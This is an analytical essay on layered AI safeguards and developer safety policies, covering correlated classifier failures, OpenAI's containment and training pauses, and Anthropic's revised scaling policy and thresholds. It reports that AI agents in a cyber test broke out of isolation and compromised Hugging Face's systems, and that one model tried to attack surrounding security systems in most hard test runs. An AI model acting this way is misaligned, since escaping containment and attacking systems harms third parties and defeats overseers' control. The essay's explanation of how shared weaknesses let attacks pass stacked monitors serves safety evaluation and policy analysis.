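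| Share of misses with a common cause | All three fail | Expected successes in 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 500 |

For a 10% share, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Even a safeguard that misses 1 attack in 10 would cut that rate to 1 in 10,000 if it missed them for unrelated reasons.

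Common causes of failure are easy to find in AI systems. The model that refuses harmful requests and the classifiers that check it may be language models trained on similar data, so a disguised request that misleads one may mislead the others. One configuration error can switch off several checks. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a search for jailbreaks after the fact. It planned to train the classifiers on what the other layers and the bug bounty discovered. This should fix known weaknesses quickly, but an attack that none of those sources detects will be missing from the training data.

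The same plan suggested that a small, cheap model could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. This saves money, but it does not provide two chances to catch an attack, because the stronger model never checks conversations that the small one wrongly clears.

Testers can look for common causes by collecting attacks that beat the first safeguard and trying them on the second. In the example with a 10% share, the second safeguard misses 1% of all attacks but about 11% of those that beat the first. With 100 such attacks, testers would expect about 11 misses, compared with 1 if the safeguards failed independently, so even a small test should reveal the problem. The third safeguard would miss about 93% of the attacks that had beaten the first two. A developer that reports only how each safeguard performs alone would not see this figure. Attackers will also look for the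 shared weakness, so the share of successful attacks that exploit it is likely to grow after release.

### The Hugging Face incident

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that every safeguard is switched on. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relied on the test environment's isolation to contain the agents.

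OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring about the products, but testers often remove a model's refusals and filters to measure its full ability. Safety then depends entirely on the isolation of the test environment. Better elicitation can therefore make a test more dangerous, even as it makes an inability argument more reliable.

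OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August. Astra had not taken part in the incident, but OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the same test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

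By the 3/p rule, 100 independent tests without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate in tests of this kind is below about 3%. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions while it is in use, so it does not rely on the test result alone. It hopes that future models will be aligned well enough that the monitors never have to act.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended the work on safeguards to every stage of training. OpenAI later introduced safety cases for training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor. Unlike a safety case for a product, one for training doesn't involve outside customers, so it mostly has to cover the actions of the model itself and of insiders. The model's ability also changes during the run, so an argument that was sound in the first week may not hold in the fifth. The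 developer therefore has to show that isolation and monitoring would contain both the model it has already tested and the one that training might produce.

### Anthropic's third policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause if protections were not ready. It also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to regard as too rigid. (The sixfold buffer had already gone in 2024.)

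The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that risk is low, but can choose what evidence to use.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What the industry should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as level 3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
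| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same for well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, improve security and test alignment | Neither states nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

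Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

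The argument is plausible if rivals would continue and are less careful. But every developer can use it, and if each one continues because the others will, nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer a general pause.

Anthropic tried to deal with this through conditional promises. If it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so the promises may seldom take effect. A revision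 in April clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but did not require it to.

The policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months. They must discuss the risk that remains after safeguards, including risks that Anthropic considers significant in absolute terms but small compared with those from its competitors. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report.

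These reports look much like safety cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. It also includes Claude's review of the argument. Several claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Readers can see where the argument might fail, but they cannot calculate a margin from these phrases.

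### Did the thresholds move?

Zvi accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises other people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, Zvi calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

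Critics also say that the thresholds moved as models approached them and competition grew. The automated-research threshold is the best test of this claim because Anthropic revised it twice in 2026. Version 3.0 described AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The April revision specified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 added that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

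The July change matters when other sources of progress slow down. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year at its fastest, before AI contributed much. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years of growth into one, an 81-fold rise. Now suppose human researchers alone could manage only threefold growth a year, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of threefold growth make a ninefold rise, but progress is no faster than it was at its earlier peak, so the threshold is not crossed.

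Anthropic reasonably explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may simply continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But under the revised definition, AI could do most of the research without reaching the threshold, and Anthropic adopted that definition when its models were already close.

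In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. That leaves a margin of 1.5%, and nobody can measure the acceleration nearly that precisely. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

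On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

This counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a company that only wanted to avoid its threshold could have waited for more data. The rule was also sensible, because the research behind a speedup is already done by the time it shows up in benchmark scores, and acting on a forecast preserves some margin. But Zinner points out that the filing omits both which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

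The stronger criticism is that a threshold gives less protection if crossing it requires less, even when the threshold itself stays in the same place. Under the first policy, a model that crossed a threshold without the required protections had to wait. Under the third, Anthropic has its own plan to carry out but need not meet the stricter standard it recommends for the industry. Nathan Calvin, another critic, lists the loss of the unilateral commitments among his objections to the company's conduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including strict biological filters and the delay of its Mythos model (Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

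In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Anthropic's policy therefore has no separate threshold for the cyber ability that put Astra at OpenAI's highest level.

### Will companies make strong arguments?

Strong arguments can replace fixed protections only if companies can produce such arguments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, which justify great confidence that the risk is very low.

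The record so far gives some support to his doubt. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, but under the new policy the safety margin depends on the argument for it. Also in February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out its earlier threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

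Competition makes the problem worse, because a rival may get ahead while a company prepares a thorough argument. Amodei now wants governments to remove part of that pressure, though he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under these laws, regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable.

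Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to meet a higher standard before starting the training. A six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It shows that a company can still slow down without a binding promise, though Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet.
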